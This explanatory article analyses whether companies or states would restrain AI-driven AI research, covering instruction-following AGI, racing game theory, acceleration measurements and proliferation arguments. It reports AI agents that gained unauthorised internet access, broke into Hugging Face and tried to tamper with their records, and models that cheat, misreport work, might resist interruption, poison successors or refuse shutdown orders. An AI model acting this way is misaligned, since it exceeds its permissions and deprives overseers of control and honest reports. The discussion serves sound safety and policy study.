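# Competitive and geopolitical pressure against restraining AI-driven AI research

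## What does it mean to restrain AI-driven AI research?

AI-driven AI research, also commonly called automated AI R&D, is AI research and development that AI systems largely carry out themselves. The systems write code, run experiments, produce training data and sometimes choose what to try next. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, but the idea stayed a thought experiment for half a century. By 2026 the leading AI companies had handed most of their coding, and part of their research, to their own models.

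The limiting case is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors with no human involvement. Nobody has achieved this, but AI-driven research might transform the field well before that point. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which such research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The group includes people from the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but could also leave people unable to oversee what the systems are doing and turn one state's modest military lead into a decisive one.

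Restraint means deliberately forgoing capability gains that a company or state could have had from AI-driven AI research. A company that wants to automate its laboratory but lacks the chips is not showing restraint. Pacing is a mild form of restraint that slows capability growth, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Both pacing and stopping involve a sacrifice, because delay postpones cures as well as dangers, and the sacrifice is greater if rivals carry on. The debate is about whether a company or state would make that sacrifice and sustain it over time.

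### An AI that stops when told

Much of that debate assumes an instruction-following AGI (artificial general intelligence), a generally capable AI whose central aim is to do what its authorised users tell it to do, including stopping. Its principal is the person, company or government whose instructions it follows. No such system exists yet. Today's models follow instructions most of the time, but Chan and colleagues note that they sometimes disobey, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

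The main alternative is an AI that pursues human values directly, acting on its own understanding of what is good for people. To launch it safely, its designers would have to define those values well enough for a far more capable system to act on them unsupervised. Advocates of instruction-following think this is not yet possible, and that their own approach requires less. The AI has to understand what its principal means by an instruction, which language models already do fairly well, and to check before doing anything large or hard to undo.

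The AI also needs to aim to follow whatever instructions its principal gives next. If it cared only about the last order it received, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from changing that order.

Suppose a company asks its AGI to cut the running costs of a data centre, and the AGI plans to switch off some monitoring tools. The company asks to see the plan, notices the problem, forbids that step and adds a standing instruction about monitoring. Nobody had to foresee the mistake when training the system. On this view, a roughly obedient AI can become more reliably obedient because the people in charge can stop it, question it, give it new instructions and get its help finding its own faults.

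There are good objections to this argument. If training has produced a system that deceives its principal from the start, its answers are worth nothing, so the argument holds only if training has worked at least in part. An AI that pursued obedience to an extreme might resist interruption in order to finish its task, or nudge its principal towards orders that are easy to carry out. The principal may also be the weak point, because an AI can tell people what they want to hear on questions they can't quickly check. One such question is whether today's safety methods will still work on a much more capable system, which is what a principal would most need answered honestly before letting research resume.

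Correction also takes time. Somebody has to notice a problem, ask about it, think about the answer and then re-instruct or retrain the system. Advocates concede that the scheme would probably fail if an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, but they expect that change to take months or years.

An order not to improve AI would protect that time. While it holds, the gap in ability between the AI and the people checking it does not widen. Those people also keep checking the same system, which may matter just as much. When AI-driven research produces a better architecture or learning method, the company will want to adopt it, and people's trust in the old system does not automatically carry over to the new one. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors, and building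 fewer successors would give it fewer chances to do so.

However, the order restrains the AI only if the AI already obeys. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. In July 2026 these agents coordinated with each other, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Instructions to systems like these need to be backed by monitoring and technical barriers.

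### Four forms of restraint

The simplest form of restraint is to order the AI not to work on making AI more capable. The principal can give this order easily and withdraw it just as easily, which suits someone who is unsure whether restraint is wise but makes the order weak as a promise to anyone else. Outsiders also cannot see the order. Companies use their new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues think that substantial automation of research could happen without anyone outside noticing. They also think existing reporting laws either cover this internal use inadequately or do not specify what companies must report.

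The order is also hard to word because software advances take many forms, including more efficient training, better synthetic data and better management of research teams. An AI that tidies up a training pipeline improves AI a little, and so does one that builds tools for detecting deception in models, if engineers can also use those tools to debug the models. Banning all of this would stop much safety work, but exempting safety work would allow a good deal of capability work.

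Under a waiting period, nobody may use a new model to improve later ones until a fixed time after its training (Anthropic's period is 14 days). Research with older models can continue in the meantime. The rule targets this step because a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

How much a waiting period slows AI research depends on how long each generation of models takes. The largest training runs can now last three months or more. If a new model arrives every three months, a two-week wait lengthens the cycle by about a sixth at most. If the cycle shrank to two weeks, the same wait would double it. A waiting period would therefore slow research slightly now and much more during an intelligence explosion, which is arguably the desired effect.

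A limit on pace or inputs sets a ceiling instead. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given time. Such a limit directly addresses what people worry about, but somebody has to measure the rise, and the measurements lag. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites Anthropic's admission, in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. Inputs such as chips are easier to count, but a cap on chips doesn't stop better methods from getting more out of them.

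A full halt stops all work on more capable systems, by people as well as by AI. It requires giving up the most, and its wording leaves the fewest loopholes, but an outsider checking compliance would still have to distinguish a data centre that serves customers from one that is training a successor. A narrower halt might pause only the computing jobs that do automated research. Chan and colleagues support preparing mechanisms for such pauses, but note that a government could abuse a badly designed one to slow every company except a favoured one.

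### How far the automation has gone

How much any of these restraints would slow research depends on how much of the research AI systems now do. Until November 2026, nearly all the figures came from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also tracks how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead", meaning they complete it with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues give that share as 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August, while Anthropic's account starts from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings.

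In September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern". It meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

None of this measures how fast AI is improving. A company could automate a quarter of its research tasks and speed up only slightly if the other three quarters limit its pace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, therefore includes a threshold for the pace of progress. According to Zinner, the threshold is met when progress doubles, meaning that one year brings as much as two years would have brought at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring more staff or buying more chips would not be enough, and the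 trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model on September 22, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Anthropic also judged the model far from able to substitute for its research staff.

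Six weeks later, outside evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control of the process. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR's overall estimate was also about double, with a wider range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

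METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are the kind that benchmarks capture but only part of what researchers do. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, believing on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They may be overestimating, or they may be right about their own tasks while the research as a whole still has to wait for experiments and computing power.

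On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card that judged, with stated uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that the card estimated an acceleration of 1.88 times, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 re-runs of the statistical fit came out at 2 or more. He is right that these numbers cannot support a confident claim that the acceleration was below 2. On November 10 Anthropic amended its prospectus and declared the threshold met, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

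METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line even earlier, with its models of July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not. Either way, the September finding no longer matches what Anthropic believes about its current position.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much restraint would slow a company down. Suppose Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for at least half of the extra 0.9. If the company stopped using AI in its research, it would drop to between 1 and 1.45 times the old pace, losing roughly a quarter to a half of its current speed. The real loss could well be larger, because the estimate leaves out the help AI already gave before October 2025 and assumes that people could smoothly take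 back work they have stopped doing by hand.

### Racing and holding back as a game

How much such a loss matters depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a compact way to describe the problem. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to race (use AI-driven research at full speed) or to hold back, without knowing the other's choice. In the tables below, 4 is a developer's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's number comes first.

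In the first table, racing pays whatever the rival does.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the choice that does best whatever the other player does. B's position is the same, so both race and get 2 each, even though both know they would get 3 each if they both held back. This result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this game a prisoner's dilemma.

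In the second table, each holds back if it expects the other to.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each player now prefers joint restraint to racing alone. If B holds back, A does best by holding back too (4 against 3), but if B races, A still does best by racing (2 against 1). Neither choice is dominant any more, and there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. This is called a trust game or an assurance game.

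Whether A does better by holding back depends on how much it trusts B to do the same. If the numbers are amounts of value and *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If being left behind were worth 0 instead of 1, *p* would have to exceed two thirds. A developer that saw a 60% chance of its rival holding back would therefore hold back in the first case and race in the second, even though it valued joint restraint equally in both.

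In reality, there are more than two developers, and they choose repeatedly and can pick speeds in between. Still, the tables isolate a real disagreement about how much winning alone would be worth. Someone who expects the winner to stay in control of its AI and dominate everyone else will think the first table is closer to the truth. Someone who expects an unchecked race to end with a system that nobody controls will think the second is. Obedient AI makes it easier for a principal to hold back, because the principal can simply tell the AI to do so, but it also makes winning alone more attractive, because the winner could use what it had built.

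The tables also show when it matters that others can see one's restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, B races even if it knows that A is holding back. In the trust game, B would hold back too if it knew this, but a private order to an AI does not give B that knowledge. Outside inspection might, but publishing what inspectors find may also help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right,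 in which case some of the evidence a rival would need in order to trust Anthropic would also help that rival race.

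## Would whoever holds an obedient AGI tell it to stop improving AI?

Suppose researchers build an AGI that stops when its principal tells it to. The principal still has to want it to stop, and to go on wanting this while other people acquire AGIs of their own. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in neuroscience, doubts that this would last. He explained why in August 2024 in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. His argument has four steps:

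1. The first AGIs will follow the orders of the people who run them.
2. If AI takes months or years to go from human level to far beyond it (a "slow takeoff"), the first holder of an AGI will find it difficult and dangerous to prevent others from building theirs.
3. AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement will therefore spread to more and more holders.
4. These holders will face something like a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which whoever drops restraint first probably wins.

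Herd thinks this could end in extinction or a permanent dystopia. He offers no data or formal model to support the argument, and he asks readers to refute it if they can.

Dropping restraint here involves two decisions: telling the AGI to improve itself as fast as possible in secret, and later using the result to overpower everyone else. Even a holder with no wish to dominate anyone has a reason to make the first decision and let AI-driven research continue, because the second-best AGI may not protect it against the best.

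### Will obedient AGI spread?

The claim that the first AGIs will take orders has the most support. Herd expects the people who run AGI projects to like power and to prefer their own values to humanity's. The technical case for instruction-following gives them a respectable reason to build the obedient AGI they already want. Customers also pay for AI that serves their own goals, and in the discussion under *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd agrees that profit pushes developers toward instruction-following. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he was more confident that developers would try this approach but less confident that it would be easy. He also noted that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the first AGI may combine instruction-following with trained refusals.

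It is much less clear whether the first holder could stop everyone else. Writers on AI safety call this a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. In a slow takeoff, the first AGI would have only a modest lead. Herd thinks whoever controls it would have to disrupt existing projects and then watch for new ones, and that this might fail or escalate to nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve. He thinks a government would be more likely than a company to try, and also more likely to start a war by trying.

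Commenters on the post pointed out a tension between the claims that the first holder to attack wins and that pivotal acts are too difficult. A winning first attack would itself be a pivotal act. If stopping everyone else really is too difficult, the attacker hasn't won, because somebody can still build a new AGI and displace the attacker. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody, so decent people might put it off and leave the worst actor to carry it out.

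That reply works only if attackers' prospects improve over time. An early AGI would have to be too weak to stop rivals without unacceptable consequences, while a later one would have to be strong enough to defeat rivals who by then have strong AGIs too. This could happen, but a slow takeoff also gives defenders time to prepare.

How far AGI spreads also depends on its cost. If building one still requires enormous data centres, only a few companies and states may have one for years, even if nobody tries to stop the others. The meaning of "capable of self-improvement" matters too. An AGI that does AI research about as well as a good human team could improve itself in a weak sense, but its holder would not race ahead of everyone else with few chips.

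### When would the first to drop restraint win?

The prisoner's dilemma in this argument depends on offence beating defence. If defenders could reliably block an attack, a holder who secretly improved its AGI would gain some advantage over its rivals but could not dominate them. The earlier steps don't depend on this assumption, and one of them, that other projects are hard to stop, is more plausible if defence is strong.

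The dilemma also depends on secrecy. If rivals could see a holder resume AI-driven research, they could resume their own or act together against it before its lead became decisive. The dilemma would then be repeated, and fear of retaliation could lead each side to keep its promise. Large data centres are hard to hide, but it is easy to hide what happens inside them. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders could miss substantial automation inside a company. This suggests that a known developer could break a promise of restraint more easily than an unknown one could build an AGI in secret.

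Eli Tyre works out the conditions in more detail in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. He starts from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that the first holders of a safe AGI must use it to stop anyone from building an unsafe one. Tyre concludes that the claim holds if some form of conflict favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if a holder can prepare for such a conflict quietly or with few resources.

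Tyre says a conflict favours intelligence when a small advantage in intelligence makes up for a large disadvantage in resources. One of his examples is AI research itself, where one company has a smarter model and its competitor has ten times the computing power. If the company with the smarter model progresses faster, someone who gets ahead in secret can stay ahead with few chips. If the company with more computing power progresses faster, the rivals who kept their promise can catch up once they notice, because they still have most of the chips between them.

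Cost matters because governments can enforce bans on things that are expensive and conspicuous. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, yet only about nine states have them, because they require scarce uranium and are difficult to develop. Tyre is not much reassured by this, because governments would have to predict which weapons future AIs might invent and ban them in advance. If they could do that, he thinks, they should simply ban AGI.

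Tyre expects his conditions to hold because an aggressor chooses where to fight. Defenders may be safe in nine areas out of ten, but the aggressor will attack in the tenth. A reader objected that such openings have been rare in history. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still did not crush it, and German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War without winning the war. Tyre says he is unsure what to make of this, but suggests that aggressors usually want to seize a country rather than annihilate it, and that people mostly remember the wars in which neither side had an overwhelming advantage.

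Tyre also argues that a balance favouring defenders wouldn't last, because within months a new generation of AI would make new technologies possible, which might shift it towards attackers. This argument depends on AI continuing to improve. If every holder stopped improving it, dangerous inventions would presumably arrive more slowly, and a balance favouring defenders might last much longer. Joint restraint could therefore greatly benefit holders who feel safe now.

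Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reaches a conclusion close to theirs in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* Herd summarises Byrnes's main concern as misaligned AGIs that attack ruthlessly before society has strengthened its defences. Herd thinks this less likely because he expects instruction-following mostly to work and the first principals to avoid giving apocalyptic orders. If Byrnes is right, a principal who holds back has to fear both ambitious rivals and well-meaning principals who lose control of their systems.

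The law may also favour attackers. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) point out that people who use AI for defence have to obey the law, while attackers can ignore it. A police AI, for instance, could act only after somebody had committed a crime, and only on its own state's territory. Lawful defenders also have advantages, including money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Overall, otto.barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain, so the world could still face an existential threat after solving alignment.

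Their legal point applies to restraint too. Unless a law forbids AI-driven AI research, a holder who secretly resumes it has committed no crime, and nobody has the authority to step in while doing so is still easy. Herd conceded in his reply to the two writers that defensive measures could provide months or years of improved safety, but he doubted that they would work against an AI that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level.

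### Three holders or thirty

Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of superhuman AIs controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely unless those AIs devise new ways of cooperating.

Restraint is less likely to last if more actors hold an obedient AGI. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance each year of dropping restraint, independently of the others, and that one defection ends restraint for everybody. With three holders, the chance that restraint survives ten years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. With thirty holders, it is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

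The 1% is invented, and the true figure would probably rise with the number of holders, because each would have more rivals to fear. In the trust game described earlier, a developer with one rival holds back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If we again treat rivals as independent, a developer that has two and needs both to hold back must be about 71% sure of each. With twenty-nine rivals, it must be nearly 98% sure of each.

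Thirty holders are also more likely to include someone with unusual aims. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), Herd mentions people who see themselves as future god-emperors or who have religious visions of a remade world. Such a person may prefer to win alone whatever the others do. Everyone else may be playing a trust game, but they can't rely on trust if one player wants something different and they don't know which.

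Yudkowsky's view also depends on how many actors have the technology. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says he thinks at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He is pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them.

A larger group could be safer in one respect. A commenter on Herd's post observed that everyone else naturally allies against an aggressor, and suggested that nuclear deterrence had grown stronger as more states acquired weapons. Whether the same holds for AGI depends on Tyre's question of whether intelligence or resources would decide a conflict. If resources would, twenty-nine holders can overwhelm one defector, provided they notice in time. But a defector whose AGI is far ahead may do about as well against twenty-nine opponents as against two if intelligence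 is decisive.

### Acting before AGI spreads

Two days after publishing his post, Herd revised it to say that he now expected the first holders to attempt a pivotal act before self-improving AGI could spread, even at some risk, because the danger of proliferation seemed so obvious. He hopes they will declare a global moratorium on AGI development, promise to share the benefits widely, and use their own AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then have the AGI work out how to build a successor with good values of its own, and launch it before somebody worse could take control.

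Even in this hopeful version, the first holder has a reason to keep improving its AGI. The holder enforces the moratorium but isn't bound by it, and to find and stop hidden projects, its AGI must stay ahead of whatever they might build. The holder could perhaps slow down once it was sure that everyone else had stopped, but the others would have to trust that it had done so.

Planning to shut rivals down might make matters worse. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* disputes the view that a team with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects. It argues that the case for doing so is flawed and that the idea harms institutions that adopt it. Rivals who expected to be shut down would also have good reason to hurry. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Herd writes that anyone calling for a race to AGI should also promise to share the gains with the whole world, since foreign powers that see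 hostile intentions have "little choice but to race us".

By 2025 Herd was looking to governments to keep the number of AGI holders small. In his post on government control, he suggests that the United States and China might limit the spread of AGI much as Washington and Moscow limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries that complied would receive a share of the wealth, and those that didn't would face AI-aided surveillance and interference. He also expects governments to be more patient than companies. But government control could concentrate power in dangerous hands and turn a commercial race into one between states with a history of distrust. He doesn't decide whether it would be better on balance.

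Who holds an AGI also affects who can overrule the holder. A government can monitor a company within its borders and take it over if it becomes too powerful, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out, but those constraints don't apply to the government's own project. Whether a company keeps a promise of restraint therefore depends partly on its government, which could enforce the promise or order the company to break it.

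An alliance might do better than a ban. One commenter proposed that the first holder instruct its AGI to serve humanity as a whole and invite others to join, in the hope that more would join than act alone. Joining is attractive if the alliance is too far ahead for anyone acting alone to catch up. Yudkowsky similarly advises anyone who would rather coordinate to join whoever is in front, if that person also seems to prefer not to destroy the world. He thinks this is worthwhile even if it delays the end of the world by only a year.

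*Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight, out of concern that states may recognise a decisive capability only in hindsight and so be tempted to strike before a rival reaches one. Members would gain less from defecting because they would already share in the results. However, an alliance that discourages outsiders by outpacing them has to keep improving its AI as long as they keep competing. It can slow down only as far as its lead allows, so its members have an interest in getting everyone with a serious AI project to join.

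### The ability to hold back and the motive

Obedience lets a principal restrain an AGI but provides no motive to do so. The motive has to come from elsewhere, such as fear of losing control, the law, conscience, or confidence that rivals are holding back too. Obedience may even weaken the fear of losing control, because somebody who is sure that a more capable AI would obey has less selfish reason to stop improving it. Herd's 2024 post on instruction-following includes a warning that spreading the belief that superhuman AI can be controlled increases the incentive to race.

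In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that even if people knew how to control a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), they would still lack the institutions to stop people, companies and governments from abusing it. *Who's Driving?* (2025) adds that states might start a war merely because they believed a rival was making progress. Such a war would do its damage before anybody had an AGI to give orders to.

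One hopeful reply is that every principal will have a very capable adviser. An AGI that checks its orders before acting ought to warn its principal that a race will end badly, and it may find a way to cooperate that people have missed. This would help most if the principals are in a trust game and misjudge one another, and much less if a principal understands the danger and still prefers to win. The advice could also make conflict more likely. In Herd's original scenario, an AGI's explanation of what proliferation would mean might give a timid principal the nerve to move against its rivals.

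An AI with values of its own could go beyond advising and refuse an order to race because of the danger to everyone else. A commenter on Herd's 2025 post argues for moving in this direction, because instruction-following does not resolve conflicts between principals and an AI can weigh harm to others only if it understands and applies human values.

An AI that can refuse an order to race can also refuse an order to stop, so people lose much of their ability to correct mistakes. If its designers got its values slightly wrong, they may be unable to fix them. Good values don't guarantee restraint either. Such an AI might judge that curing diseases sooner justifies the risk, or that its own side must win because the rival is worse. Because people would lose so much of their ability to correct mistakes, Herd would probably choose instruction-following for a first AGI, although he would rather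 nobody built one yet.

He acknowledges that an obedient AI has a reason to avoid being shut down if it cares most about receiving its next instruction. He therefore suggests a ranked list of standing orders: shut down when told, then stay open to new instructions, then do the current task. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack". Outsiders can also "jailbreak" today's models, using cleverly worded requests to get round their restrictions, and an AGI with the same weakness might follow a stranger's order to resume the research that its principal had stopped. An AGI meant both to obey and to refuse some orders may also, if it remembers its own reasoning, resolve conflicts between its goals in ways its developers did not foresee.

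A developer determined to win would prefer an obedient AI to one that might refuse to race. In the discussion of Herd's original post, one participant noted that people can easily remove the values from an openly available model without much loss of capability. A refusal would therefore mainly restrain those who had accepted that limit in advance, and their rivals might not have.

Herd's preferred route is to start with obedience and use the obedient AGI to work out how to build one with good values. He calls this a gamble that the people building AGI may feel compelled to take, because they see someone else building it first as an existential threat to their own values and goals. The plan also requires the principal to eventually give up the control it worked to keep from its rivals.

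## How much would the first to automate AI research gain?

How willing a company or state is to hold back depends partly on how much it thinks it would gain by getting ahead. The largest gain discussed in the debate is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". A company that outsells its competitors doesn't meet that standard, and neither does a state with somewhat better drones.

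A developer would gain such an advantage in stages. It would start with a research lead of perhaps a few months, then automate its research and begin to advance faster than its rivals. This faster progress would make its AI far more capable than theirs, and the developer or its government would then use that AI to gain economic or military power that nobody could resist.

This can fail at any stage. Rivals may automate at the same time, research may have to wait for chips, rivals may copy the leader's models, or the AI may be very good at programming but of little use to an army. Suppose someone gives each of the three transitions (to faster research, to a capability gap, to power) a 70% chance, provided the one before it has happened. They would put the whole sequence at about 34%, so they would consider a decisive advantage less likely than not, but could still be very afraid of one.

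### How a six-month lead grows or shrinks

In an example with invented numbers, a leader and a follower each double their AI's capability every four months, and the leader is six months ahead. Capability here could be measured by the length of task an AI can complete. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the leader's AI is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8. As long as both keep the same pace, the factor stays at 2.8 however capable their systems become.

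If automation halves the leader's doubling time to two months and leaves the follower's unchanged, the leader's capability doubles six times over the next year and the follower's three times. The factor between them grows eightfold, from 2.8 to about 23.

The table shows the leader's factor after that year under different assumptions. Each of the last four rows differs in one way from the case in which only the leader automates.

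| Assumption | Leader's factor after a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody automates | 2.8 |
| Only the leader automates | 23 |
| Scarce chips hold the leader's doubling time at three months | 5.7 |
| The follower automates six months after the leader | 8 |
| The follower keeps obtaining the leader's models two months late | 2 |
| Both sides need six months to put a new model to use | 8 (for systems in use) |

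Leaks shrink the lead most because they let the follower keep pace with the leader. If chips are scarce and models also leak after two months, the leader is ahead by a factor of only about 1.6, less than before it automated anything. However, the same delay in copying gives a larger lead when the leader improves faster. A two-month delay amounts to a factor of 1.4 when capability doubles every four months, and a factor of 2 when it doubles every two.

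The example also assumes that the leader speeds up once and then keeps a steady pace. If AI-driven research kept accelerating, the lead could grow much further, even if the follower repeated each of the leader's steps six months later.

### Could automated research keep accelerating?

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about half a million tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If AI systems were as good as top human researchers and needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million such researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. This workforce would improve the software, which would allow a larger or more able workforce on the same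 chips.

The main force working against this is that ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

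Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Using the average values (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If doubling initially took 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

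The same equation shows how a lead would grow. Suppose a follower reaches full automation six months after the leader and then follows exactly the same path. It starts about 2.5 times behind in software quality, and by the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, it is nearly 40 times behind. The gap widens because the follower is still six months late, but the leader now makes far more progress in six months.

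These figures are uncertain, and for two of the three research areas the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from chips. But most estimates exclude improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of it could also stop the process directly. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) had also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if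 AI automated AI research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort, which they put at about 1
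- how strongly research effort responds to better AI, for which they have almost no direct evidence
- how strongly AI capability responds to software efficiency, which they put at about 6.5

Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index therefore has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. The index measures AI capability by combining many benchmark results into one score.

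When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower. They conclude that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough to sustain themselves, but are getting stronger.

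That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software progress cuts the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, but one estimate they cite has it falling to a tenth. If that estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% is enough.

By November, Anthropic employees were also reporting a twelvefold gain in productivity, more than the roughly tenfold gain that 16 points would bring at the threshold rate. The model they were using has presumably gained more points too, and their reports may be no more reliable than before. Still, the September result is a poor basis for confidence about 2027.

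Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on the economics blog Noahpinion from the same month, is more sceptical. Naam, a futurist who expects very rapid progress, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

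Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI automates only short stretches of the research process, each gain in capability should add less speed than the last, further acceleration needs exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet that progress had sped up.

Later evidence has weakened the last of Naam's reasons, though the others may well hold. METR's November assessment found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Noahpinion cautions that outsiders can't check the data behind this. Even if METR is right, AI can speed up a company's progress without the acceleration sustaining itself, especially while the company keeps adding staff and chips.

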